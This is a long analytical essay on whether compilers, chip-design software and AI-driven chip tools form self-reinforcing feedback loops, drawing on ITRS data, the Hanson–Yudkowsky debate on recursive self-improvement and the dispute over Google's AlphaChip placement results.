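These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. In a deliberately simple example, the ITRS equated a week of design time with about 1% of performance, because rival chips improve at about that rate. At that rate, saving two months improves performance by nearly 9%. If 50% faster computers make the next chip 9% better, the loop gain is just under 0.2. That is probably too high, because much of the yearly improvement in chips comes from better manufacturing, which doesn't arrive any sooner when a design team finishes early. The estimate also depends directly on the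 guess about waiting time, and it leaves out whatever faster computers contribute to developing manufacturing processes.

### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s the chip industry feared that its design tools were too weak for the chips its factories could make. In 1997 the research consortium SEMATECH issued the best-known warning, that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year and design productivity by about 20% (Foster, 2013, *Why the design productivity gap never happened*). The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) put the growth in chip complexity at roughly 60% a year, against the same 20% for design productivity.

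If the number of transistors on a chip grew by 40% a year and design productivity by 20%, a company that wanted to use every available transistor would need a design team 4.7 times as large after ten years. If the number of transistors grew by 60% a year, the team would need to be almost 18 times as large. Yet according to Foster, the industry never felt the effects. The ITRS measured design productivity as the number of logic gates, the elementary circuits of a chip, that one engineer designs in a year. By that measure, productivity grew by 31.2% a year between 1990 and 2011, much faster than the warnings had assumed.

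The ITRS used the example of a portable consumer chip with 48.9 million gates, whose hardware cost about $25.7 million to design in 2011. It estimated that the same work would have cost about $7.7 billion without the advances in design technology since 1993.

The calculation behind these two figures is short:

hardware design cost = (gates in the chip ÷ gates per engineer-year) × cost of an engineer-year

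Both figures imply a cost of about $630,000 per engineer-year, including pay, overheads and software licences. The chip takes about 41 engineer-years at 2011 productivity (1.2 million gates per engineer-year) and more than 12,000 at 1990 productivity (4,000 gates per engineer-year). With everything else unchanged, the chip therefore costs 300 times as much at 1990 productivity, the same factor by which productivity rose.

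### Why the estimate overstates the loop

A company facing a $7.7 billion cost to design a chip for a portable gadget would have made a simpler chip instead. The ITRS acknowledged this when it warned that, without better design methods, designs would have "less valuable content". The estimate shows that engineers with 1990 methods couldn't have designed a 2011 chip at any sensible price, but not how far chips would have progressed by 2011 if engineers had made the best of those methods.

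Most of the factor of 300 also has little to do with software. The ITRS lists how much each advance added, and those figures can be grouped by type:

| Type of advance | Introduced | Productivity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Better software for layout, checking and high-level modelling | 1993–2005 | 5.0 |
| Engineers who take a block through every design step themselves | 1995 | 1.6 |
| Reuse of existing blocks in new chips | 1997–2007 | 18.5 |
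| Many identical processor cores on one chip | 2009 | 2.0 |
| All together | 1993–2009 | 300 |

If the design software alone had not improved, the chip would have cost about $127 million to design, five times the actual cost. A company might have paid that for a product that sold well. The software's true contribution is probably somewhat larger, since engineers need good tools to fit bought-in blocks together and check the result.

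Counting gates also overstates how much design work goes into reuse. An engineer who copies a finished core onto a chip eight times is counted as having designed eight times as many gates. Numetrics, a company that sold software for measuring design productivity, found little correlation between a chip's transistor count and the effort of designing it, partly because analogue circuits take much more work than digital ones.

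The data may also be thin. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011), a report from the industry's main design conference, relays complaints that the ITRS cost chart drew on one company's figures for a single design. The ITRS also cites a Japanese working group whose productivity estimates for 1999 were 6 to 12 times higher than its own. Using those estimates would widen the gap between the two costs. An estimate that can shift this much shows little more than the scale of the change.

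The biggest problem with using the ITRS comparison to measure the loop is that it covers tools many generations apart, while loop gain concerns a single round. At the average rate behind the table, better software raises productivity by only about 26% over three years, which is about one chip generation. Programmers at EDA companies produced much of that gain by inventing better methods, and they would have produced some of it even on the old computers.

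### Eighteen times the research for the same rate of progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each generation of chips had made the next one much easier to develop, the industry should have been able to keep up its pace with fewer researchers, or speed up with the same number.

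"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates how many researchers the chip industry's research spending could have hired. It adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then divides the total by the average income of university-educated workers. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts grew no faster than before. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by 6.8% a year and halved roughly every ten years.

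The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions and found a fall under every one, by factors from 8 to 352. The highest figure covers only Intel and AMD, and it reflects the growth of those companies more than the difficulty of improving chips. Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its spending was almost bound to grow much faster than the total.

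These researchers had far better computers and design software in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues point out that help from other fields would appear in their data as higher research productivity, and the same applies to help from the industry's own tools. Without these tools, the 18-fold increase would have been larger, though nobody can say by how much. The ITRS figures can't be used to estimate the difference, because they cover the design of a single product, while Bloom and colleagues also include research on chip manufacturing.

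A tool can be indispensable without speeding anything up. Suppose the number of gates to design on a chip doubles every two years, while design productivity rises by 31.2% a year, the rate in the ITRS data, or a factor of 1.72 every two years. After twenty years, a company would need a team about 4.5 times as large to finish a chip on the old schedule. With no improvement in productivity, it would need a team 1,024 times as large. The industry would have stopped without these advances, but even with them it had to hire more engineers every year to maintain its pace.

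A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series objects to the word "harder", arguing that exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling therefore adds far more transistors than the first did, so it should be no surprise that it takes more people. This is a reasonable point about what researchers achieved, but it matters less for feedback, because loop gain compares one percentage improvement with another.

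The same data also offer some evidence for strong feedback. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled a little over four times. That is about five doublings in transistor count for each doubling of effort, or between 2.5 and 7 under the other definitions. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys also doubles about five times for each doubling of hardware research.

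With returns that high, the loop must be weak at another step. More research leads to much better chips, but better chips add little to the amount of research because people do most of it. Forethought's argument about chips concerns a future in which AI systems do all of this research. More computing power would then mean more researchers, so better chips could greatly increase the amount of research.

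### Faster lithography and overnight cell design

Since 2024, vendors have reported very large speedups for individual steps of chip design. Mask preparation is a good case for judging these speedups, because one company has published figures from both trials and later use.

NVIDIA (2024) announced that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, was starting to use NVIDIA's cuLitho software in production. The software moves mask calculations from CPUs to GPUs. In joint tests, it made these calculations 45 times faster for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster for conventional ones. NVIDIA said that 350 GPU systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems. A new AI method was supposed to double the speed again.

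Two years later, NVIDIA (2026) reported a gain at TSMC of 20% to 50% in "cost effectiveness or cycle time", at the same cost of ownership. NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference, but the two announcements use different measures. A GPU system costs much more than a CPU system, so a large speedup per machine can mean only a modest saving per dollar. The tests may also have left out parts of the job that the software speeds up less.

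The later figure is better evidence about the loop. According to NVIDIA, one set of masks can take 30 million hours of CPU time. On 40,000 CPUs, that is about a month. If TSMC used the whole gain for speed, it would save between five days and just over two weeks per mask set, in a cycle that lasts years. The saving may matter more while TSMC is developing a new manufacturing process, because many process changes require recalculating the masks.

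NVIDIA's best-known example from its own design work is NVCell, a program that designs cells. Every new manufacturing process needs a new version of the company's library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2026 that producing one used to take eight people about ten months and that NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU (quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*). NVCell learned by trial and error. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, it receives a reward for each broken layout rule it fixes and a small penalty for every step, and its cells match or beat human designs on area, power and speed.

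This saving of 80 person-months is real but not recent. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*, Dally described the same automation when the H100, a GPU from 2022, was NVIDIA's latest. The effect on any one chip is also limited. Even the ITRS's portable-device chip, far smaller than a modern GPU, took about 490 person-months to design, and every chip NVIDIA makes on a given process can share one cell library. Automating the library gets a chip finished sooner only if the rest of the team would otherwise have been waiting for the library.

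Dally named a different bottleneck, design verification, which he calls the "really long pole" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. He also says the company is still a long way from having AI design a chip without human input. NVIDIA reported that two verification programs ran up to 1.5 times as fast on its Vera processors for selected workloads, but ChannelLife notes that it released no broader benchmarks.

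Other vendors' headline figures need the same care. Cadence advertises up to 80 times the throughput for its GPU-accelerated tools, but its own example, an electromagnetic field simulator, runs up to five times as fast as on CPUs and costs a quarter as much for the same performance. NVIDIA's announcements about cuLitho and Vera include no figure for how much sooner a whole chip was ready.

### Agents that design processors

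Faster machines do little to reduce engineers' working time. Language-model agents could reduce it by writing hardware descriptions, running the design tools and acting on the results. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey, covers dozens of such systems. Many operate existing EDA software rather than replace it. ORFS-Agent, for example, combines an agent with a conventional solver. Commercial products are moving in the same direction. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) describes a toolkit that lets agents call NVIDIA's accelerated physics and simulation programs.

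In March 2026 the startup Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. In the prompt, quoted in *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, Verkor told the agent to use OpenROAD, a free set of layout tools, and to check its design against an existing simulator of the same instruction set. Carlini's agents had a similar advantage when they could compare their compiler with GCC. The processor reached about 1.5 GHz, just short of the 1.6 GHz requested in the prompt, and Verkor compared its performance with that of a low-power Intel Celeron from 2011.

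Tom's Hardware compares the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months a commercial project takes, but the two figures cover different work. Verkor's processor is a single simple core that follows a public standard, and Verkor only simulated it. A commercial team also has to work out what customers need, combine many such blocks with memory and external connections, and get the chip through manufacturing and testing. The agent also wasn't cheap to run, since it used many tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

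Agents have since taken on harder designs. *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for this kind of research, cites a second version of Design Conductor that took 80 hours to design a chip for running AI models. This is closer to a recursive loop, since AI models could run on the chip. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), agents improve an out-of-order core, a processor that rearranges its instructions to avoid waiting.

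*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) shows more clearly how people and agents divide the work. The agents wrote, optimised and tested the hardware description. A person set the goals at each stage, approved the work, decided when to stop and proposed the main ideas, such as executing several instructions at once. The records list 115 simulations and 40 FPGA implementations by the agents assigned to carry out the work, but only four runs on a physical board.

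Chip projects across the industry show no sign yet of getting easier. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, the first-silicon success rate was still falling, from 14% in 2024, and most projects were behind schedule. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. In 2024 it also changed how it recruits survey participants, which makes comparisons with earlier surveys less reliable.

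The mix of companies designing chips has changed too. Foster, who wrote the 2024 study, says in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that the decline is industry-wide but especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy their chips and now design their own. Some of the fall may therefore reflect less experienced teams. Designs have also become more complex, with more processors, more software and stricter safety and security requirements. AI tools may already be saving these teams a lot of work, but a survey of project outcomes can't show how late the projects would have been without the tools.

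## Weak and strong recursion in the argument over compilers and chips

Compilers and chip design software have helped improve their own production for decades without causing runaway progress. Some writers conclude that AI that helps build better AI won't cause it either. Others answer that the older feedback loops lack something AI research will have. The fullest exchange was in late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. It built on an argument I. J. Good made in 1965.

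### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People will build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses them.
3. It can therefore design better machines than people can.
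4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and so on, until machine intelligence is far beyond the human level.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount and the series would level off. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap with the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence brings proportionately greater design ability. Chalmers also notes that the thesis could fail if, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. The loop gain would then be 0.5, and the whole series would add up to about 20%.

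The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. According to Chalmers, a hundred sufficiently large steps would be enough if together they reached superintelligence. But the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence, because an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic scale.

The history of compilers bears on the fourth step, though it can't refute the first three because no compiler is ultraintelligent. Chalmers points out that the process could start with a system much less intelligent than a human, if it could keep producing significantly better successors. Compilers and chip design tools did a little of this, and their history shows the results.

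### Why Hanson expected improvement to be spread out

The simplest form of the objection from existing loops is that many tools already improve their own production, none of them has led to runaway improvement, and AI is another such tool. The first two claims are true of the compilers and chip tools described so far, and the dispute is about whether AI is like them.

In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson says that one tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. ("Foom" is the debate's word for an AI rapidly improving itself.) When tools aid each other in a circle, they can improve together unusually fast, in episodes Hanson calls storms. Storms usually end quickly, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

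He then imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could become a rapidly self-improving set of tools. Engelbart's team worked on that plan for years and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

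As Hanson (2008) recounts in *Friendly Teams*, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The team's tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that a demonstration of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

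Hanson had long applied the same reasoning to AI. In a message quoted in Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson's *Is The City-ularity Near?* compares minds to cities, which work well because people got many details right. Nobody expects a theory of cities that suddenly makes one city vastly better than the rest, and Hanson expects minds to improve just as gradually. His view had changed little by 2019, when AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* recorded him as saying that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones, and that innovation in intelligence should be no different.

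He also had reasons to expect the gains to reach many firms. Companies buy inputs from one another, so a winner's success benefits its suppliers. Information leaks, and shared standards make it easier for rivals to use what they learn. He thinks such leaks are the main reason farming and industry left their winners less far ahead than earlier transitions did.

These arguments are more about who benefits from progress than how fast it goes. If a company's improvements leak to its rivals, the company loses its lead, but the industry's feedback loop may get stronger because more people can build on each improvement. Engelbart's story is good evidence against a small team using better tools to outpace everyone else, but weaker evidence against acceleration across a whole industry. Hanson's own three storms are cases where growth sped up.

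### Spending the coupon or reinvesting it

Yudkowsky replied that a feedback loop can exist and still have little effect. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) gives the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He declares that he is using the power of recursion, since he has used his earnings to raise his earnings. But he spends the $500 every year, so his income rises to $100,500 and stays there.

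Suppose he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the payments. His holdings then grow by 4% a year:

holdings after t years = $100,000 × 1.04^t

Reinvested earnings double in about 18 years and double again in the next 18. To distinguish a man whose investments compound this way from one whose investments don't, Yudkowsky proposes dropping $10,000 from the sky on him and seeing whether his later income rises. It does if he always invests half of any money he finds. If he buys the same small bond every year whatever happens, the windfall makes no long-term difference. In an intermediate case, he invests 0.1% of everything he earns. That loop is repeatable, but so weak that almost any other source of growth would outweigh it.

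Yudkowsky compared a compiler that optimises itself to buying a single bond, because it speeds itself up only once. He allowed for one exception, a compiler that searches until its time runs out. If the first round made it 20% faster, the extra searching might bring the total to 24% in the second round and 24.8% in the third, approaching a limit of 25%. These figures assume a loop gain of 0.2.

The windfall test is useful because a growth curve alone can't show how strong a loop is. Proebsting's law also has compilers improving by about 4% a year, but most of that gain came from engineers' continued work rather than from earlier gains compounding. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Moore's law. If the market values computing power on a logarithmic scale, chipmakers may spend whatever it takes to reach the next multiple, and progress would look exponential with very little feedback.

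Reinvesting the coupon doesn't produce acceleration either, because the man's wealth still grows by 4% every year. Hanson objected in the comments that "recursive" was ambiguous. If it means that growth accelerates, he wrote, it remains an open question whether any given scenario is recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, many such loops don't accelerate.

### Giving Intel's engineers older and newer computers

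One regular commenter, Tim Tyler, kept replying that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law is already recursive. Yudkowsky applied the windfall test by asking how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998. He also asked how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how they worked.

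Yudkowsky guessed that neither change would matter much, and that computing power would double in 17 or 19 months instead of 18. With an 18-month doubling time, computing power grows by a factor of about 100 in ten years. If that increase shortens the doubling time to 17 months, progress is about 6% faster, so 1% more computing power would speed up progress by only about 0.01%. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never worked at Intel and invited correction from anyone who had.

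A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, disagreed. Engineers rely on physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, which limit its speed. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins, and the main limit on simulation quality was usually computing power. Yudkowsky had suggested that Intel could make do with large clusters of old machines. Jed answered that programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and much harder to change, and few people can do either.

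When Yudkowsky asked for an overall estimate, Jed guessed that chip design would speed up almost in proportion to computing power. With computers from ten years ahead, Intel could go through design cycles hundreds of times faster. But Jed had never developed manufacturing processes and assumed, conservatively, that faster computers wouldn't speed up that work at all, since much of it is physical experiments. Because manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel would have used the extra computing power to try more radical designs, and Moore's law would not have run hundreds of times faster.

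Another commenter also said the bottleneck was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. This makes the two estimates easier to reconcile, since Jed's covers one step of the loop and Yudkowsky's covers all of it. The previous section's rough loop gain for chip design, just under 0.2, implies more feedback than Yudkowsky guessed, but far less than Jed's estimate would imply if design were the only step.

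The test may also have different results when computers are taken away than when they are added. Taking them away could hurt chip design badly, because engineers can't check a modern chip by hand, while adding them helps only until something else limits the work. People who say that nobody could design today's chips on old machines are describing the effect of taking computers away, but loop gain depends on how much the next improvement adds, which is closer to the effect of adding them.

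Tyler's better objection was that Yudkowsky had defined the feedback loop too narrowly. Faster chips may have only minor direct effects inside Intel, but they also help the people who write Intel's software and design the other parts of its computers. A test that changes only the computers used at Intel leaves out these indirect effects.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky contrasted this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which the engineers are software running on the chips they design. The rest of the economy runs on those chips too, and robots keep pace with it. When chips double in speed, everyone thinks and works twice as fast.

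Write s for chip speed. In the ordinary world,

s = e^t

where t is calendar time, in units of the time chips take to improve by a factor of e, about 2.7. With an 18-month doubling time, one unit is about 26 months. Yudkowsky assumes that progress really depends on y, the amount of time the engineers have experienced, so that s = e^y. For human engineers y and t are the same, and no historical data could separate the two versions of the law. For engineers running on chips, experienced time passes at speed s:

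dy/dt = e^y

Multiplying both sides by e^(−y) and integrating gives

y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. If the engineers start at normal human speed, C is 1, and y becomes infinite after 26 months. The reason is that each doubling takes the same amount of experienced time but half as much calendar time as the one before. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Both Chalmers and Yudkowsky note that physics would prevent the infinity.

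This loop passes the windfall test easily. If the engineers received chips from six doublings ahead but no new knowledge, their progress would immediately be 64 times faster.

The outcome still depends on what the research produces. The general equation is dy/dt = R(y), where R(y) is the chip speed that y years of research can achieve:

| Chip speed achieved by research, R(y) | What happens when the engineers run on the chips |
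|---|---|
| Constant | Research continues at a steady pace and chips never improve |
| Rises towards a ceiling | Progress speeds up at first, then research settles at a steady pace |
| Proportional to y | Chip speed grows exponentially at a constant rate |
| Exponential in y | Chip speed becomes infinite in a finite time |

Yudkowsky made this point in the comments. He wrote that a function folded in on itself in this way can stall for a billion years "if its current output is flat or bounded", and that this is why self-optimising compilers don't run away. The simulated engineers could also get stuck. If chip technology stagnated for ten years of research, they would experience all ten, but at 64 times human speed the delay would last only about eight calendar weeks.

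Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. He also asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence of one kind of growth on another and a "fractional" one, and he saw no way to extend the distinction to realistic models. His complaint was fair, since the two thought experiments are extreme cases and most real loops fall between them.

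### A threshold that past cases can't locate

Weak loops may also be a poor guide to strong ones. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of fissions each fission caused. As the team pulled out the control rod in stages, the radiation rose and levelled off each time. Then k passed 1, reaching only 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes.

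The formula for loop gain also applies to a nuclear chain reaction. At k = 0.9994, each fission leads to about 1,700 fissions in total and the reaction dies out, while at k = 1.0006 it keeps growing. An observer who had seen only the earlier stages could have concluded that radiation always levels off. Similarly, a later feedback loop may keep growing even if earlier ones levelled off.

A reader, Tyrrell, replied that Fermi had a precise theory that predicted the reactor would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky had no comparable calculation for AI. He had conceded part of this in the post, where he noted that uranium atoms split the same way every time but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. The reactor shows that a threshold can exist, but not that AI research is near it. The compilers and chip tools measured so far were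 not close to it, with loop gains of roughly 0.2 or less.

Yudkowsky later tried to turn the dispute into one that evidence could settle. His 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reprinted in the book of the debate, examines "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He proposed that each side write down its expected return curves and say which of them historical evidence had already ruled out. Possible evidence included human evolution, chess programs and Moore's law.

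Hanson agreed that AIs' ability to redesign their own minds would be a new factor. But in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he argues that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, while growth has suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. One more factor is therefore unlikely to cause another such speedup, unless there is a particular reason to think it unusually powerful. He wanted to look for such reasons in the economics of growth, whose concepts researchers had already tested on other problems. A reaction to the debate published by Econlib (2013) went further, arguing that repeated gains in intelligence should get smaller over time.

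Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this kind of evidence since at least 1998, when Hanson asked what estimates of AI growth could be based on, if not other growth processes. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that he was reasoning from a design of his own. Neither had much evidence to work with at the time, because nobody had yet built an AI system that could do useful AI research.

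### What carries over from compilers to AI research

In 2021 the science fiction author Ted Chiang brought compilers back into the argument with his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, which uses them to argue that bootstrapping has limits. According to Kristian Olsen's University of Notre Dame notice, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the essay disputes the idea of programs "designing better and better versions of themselves without end".

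Compilers refute one version of the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which any program that can improve itself once can keep doing so. Whether this also applies to AI research depends on whether self-improvement there would stop for the same reasons.

The most obvious reason a compiler stops improving when it recompiles itself is that its source code stays fixed. A trained AI model is also fixed, and running it again doesn't make it smarter. But a model that works on its successor can change the training code, the data and the design, so the second round won't necessarily repeat the first.

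Freedom to change the source isn't sufficient, though, as Yudkowsky's own example of EURISKO shows. Douglas Lenat wrote this program in the 1980s using rules of thumb, some of which suggested new rules or modified existing ones, including the rules that did the modifying. EURISKO became champion at a space war game without having played a human before, and Lenat also applied it to chip design. It still ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. Automated researchers built on today's models are better than EURISKO because they have far more knowledge, but that doesn't show that each round of improvements will be as large as the last.

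Compilers also have a ceiling, because they have to preserve what a program does and so can never do better than the fastest program with the same behaviour. AI research aims to change behaviour, and Chalmers considers it unlikely that human thinking is close to the physical limits. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, calls compilers a good analogy but argues that he misreads bootstrapping. It adds that a machine-learning model can use as much computing power as it gets. These points suggest that AI has more room to improve than a compiler. That doesn't make its feedback loop strong, however, because a weak loop levels off long before it reaches its ceiling.

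Intel may be the closer comparison for AI research, because its engineers could change their designs freely but still had to wait for manufacturing. Researchers working on AI, whether human or AI, also have to wait for experiments and training runs. But an AI system doing this research runs on computer chips, as the engineers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment did, so more efficient software or faster chips would let it think faster or let a company run more copies. AI research resembles Intel's case while people do most of the thinking, and becomes more like the thought experiment as AI systems take over more of it.

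More copies of a model might also provide the large community that Hanson said tools need, and Solomonoff had already discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. But the people in Hanson's community used tools for different purposes and noticed different faults. Copies of a single model may lack that variety, as Carlini's agents did when they all got stuck on the same bugs.

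## Learned chip placement and the choice of baseline

The engineers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment ran on the chips they designed. Google has built a small loop of that kind, in which an AI system, later named AlphaChip, lays out parts of the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google uses to train its AI models. AlphaChip places a chip's macros, which are large circuit blocks such as memories. Since 2021 chip researchers have disputed whether it does this better than the methods engineers already had, as it must for the loop to improve the next chip.

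### Placement as a board game

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game like Go. The board is the chip's surface, divided into a coarse grid. At each turn the program receives as input the circuit's connections and the macros already placed (the state) and chooses a grid cell for the next macro (the action). It gets no reward until it has placed all the macros.

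Scoring a finished layout properly would mean placing every small cell and routing every wire, which takes too long to repeat thousands of times. The program therefore uses a quick estimate. Before the game starts, other software groups the chip's small cells into several hundred clusters. Once the macros are down, a simple method positions these clusters as if the wires between them were springs, and a formula gives the layout a cost. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) later tested the method with these weights:

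cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The reward is the cost with a minus sign. Density measures how tightly the parts crowd together, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. For wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around all the points that a wire must connect, then adds the rectangle's width to its height:

length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

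A graph neural network chooses the moves. It treats the circuit's components as points and their connections as lines. It computes a description of each connection from the components at its two ends, and describes each component by averaging over its connections. This works for any circuit, so the network can apply what it learned on one chip to the next, whereas older placement software starts afresh every time. Google's team pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks (separately designed sections of the chip), then trained it further on each new block.

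### Google's results and the TPUs

Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours their method produced layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers in power, performance and area. They tested it on five TPU blocks, comparing it with the engineers and with two automated methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Simulated annealing starts from a layout and makes small changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout and accepts some that worsen it, to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce, from UCSD, treats the components as electric charges that push one another apart.

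Pre-training gave the most distinctive result. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the untrained network needed 48 hours to approach the placement quality that the pre-trained network reached in six.

Google soon used the method in its products. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, sent to the factory in August 2020; 15 in the v5p, sent a year later; and 25 in Trillium, sent in October 2022. Another seven went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. Goldie and her colleagues say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind measures that lead in wirelength, and its announcement has no figure for how much faster or cheaper a whole TPU became.

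### Three challenges

Another team at Google was the first to test these claims, using 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. Its unpublished 2022 study, *Stronger Baselines*, reported that well-implemented simulated annealing beat the new method. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) says that on one of the IBM circuits, Google's method needed 60% more wire than RePlAce, partly because the coarse grid forced small macros apart. Google refused to let the team publish. An internal committee had concluded that the experiments didn't support the study's claims, and Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee scripts with which their method beat the annealing.

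*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test outside Google. The UCSD group started from Google's released code and rebuilt two functions that Google had supplied only in compiled form. On public processor designs, both annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence outperformed Google's method. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* gives the study's running times as 32.31 hours for Google's method, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence's tool. It also reports that Patrick Madden of Binghamton University averaged wirelengths over 18 chips and found that Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce, and annealing 17% more.

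Igor Markov, a specialist in placement software, then combined the two studies in a meta-analysis, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, which Communications of the ACM published in 2024. He concluded that the method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also criticized how Google had set up its comparison. The six-hour figure excluded pre-training, and nobody outside Google knew how skilled the human designers were or how long they had worked. Google had also run RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its developers had designed it to place cells individually, and running a rival under the wrong conditions can make a new method look better than it is.

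Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*. Andrew Kahng of the UCSD group helped develop RePlAce and reviewed the 2021 paper for *Nature*. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company that applies AI to chip design. Markov also alleged misreporting in the 2021 paper, which its authors deny. *Nature* announced an investigation of the paper in September 2023, completed it in April 2024, and published an addendum instead of a correction in September 2024.

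### The reply, and a second round of tests

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered that the UCSD group had tested a crippled version of AlphaChip. The group has since repeated its work, taking most of their objections into account. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, revised 2026) used three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes, for nine test cases. They used Cadence's software to take every layout through to finished wiring.

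The most serious objection was about pre-training. In 2023 the UCSD group had trained the network from scratch on every chip, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo before it had seen a game. This time the group used the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. Pre-training helped a great deal on harder circuits. It cut wirelength by 31% on BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older 45-nanometre process, and it produced layouts for two large designs on which training from scratch had failed. On the small Ariane processor it saved little time, contrary to Google's result. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip produced longer wires than annealing in seven of the nine cases. Cadence's placer beat it on wirelength in all nine, by between 9% and 34%. AlphaChip did better on timing, beating annealing in more than half of the cases.

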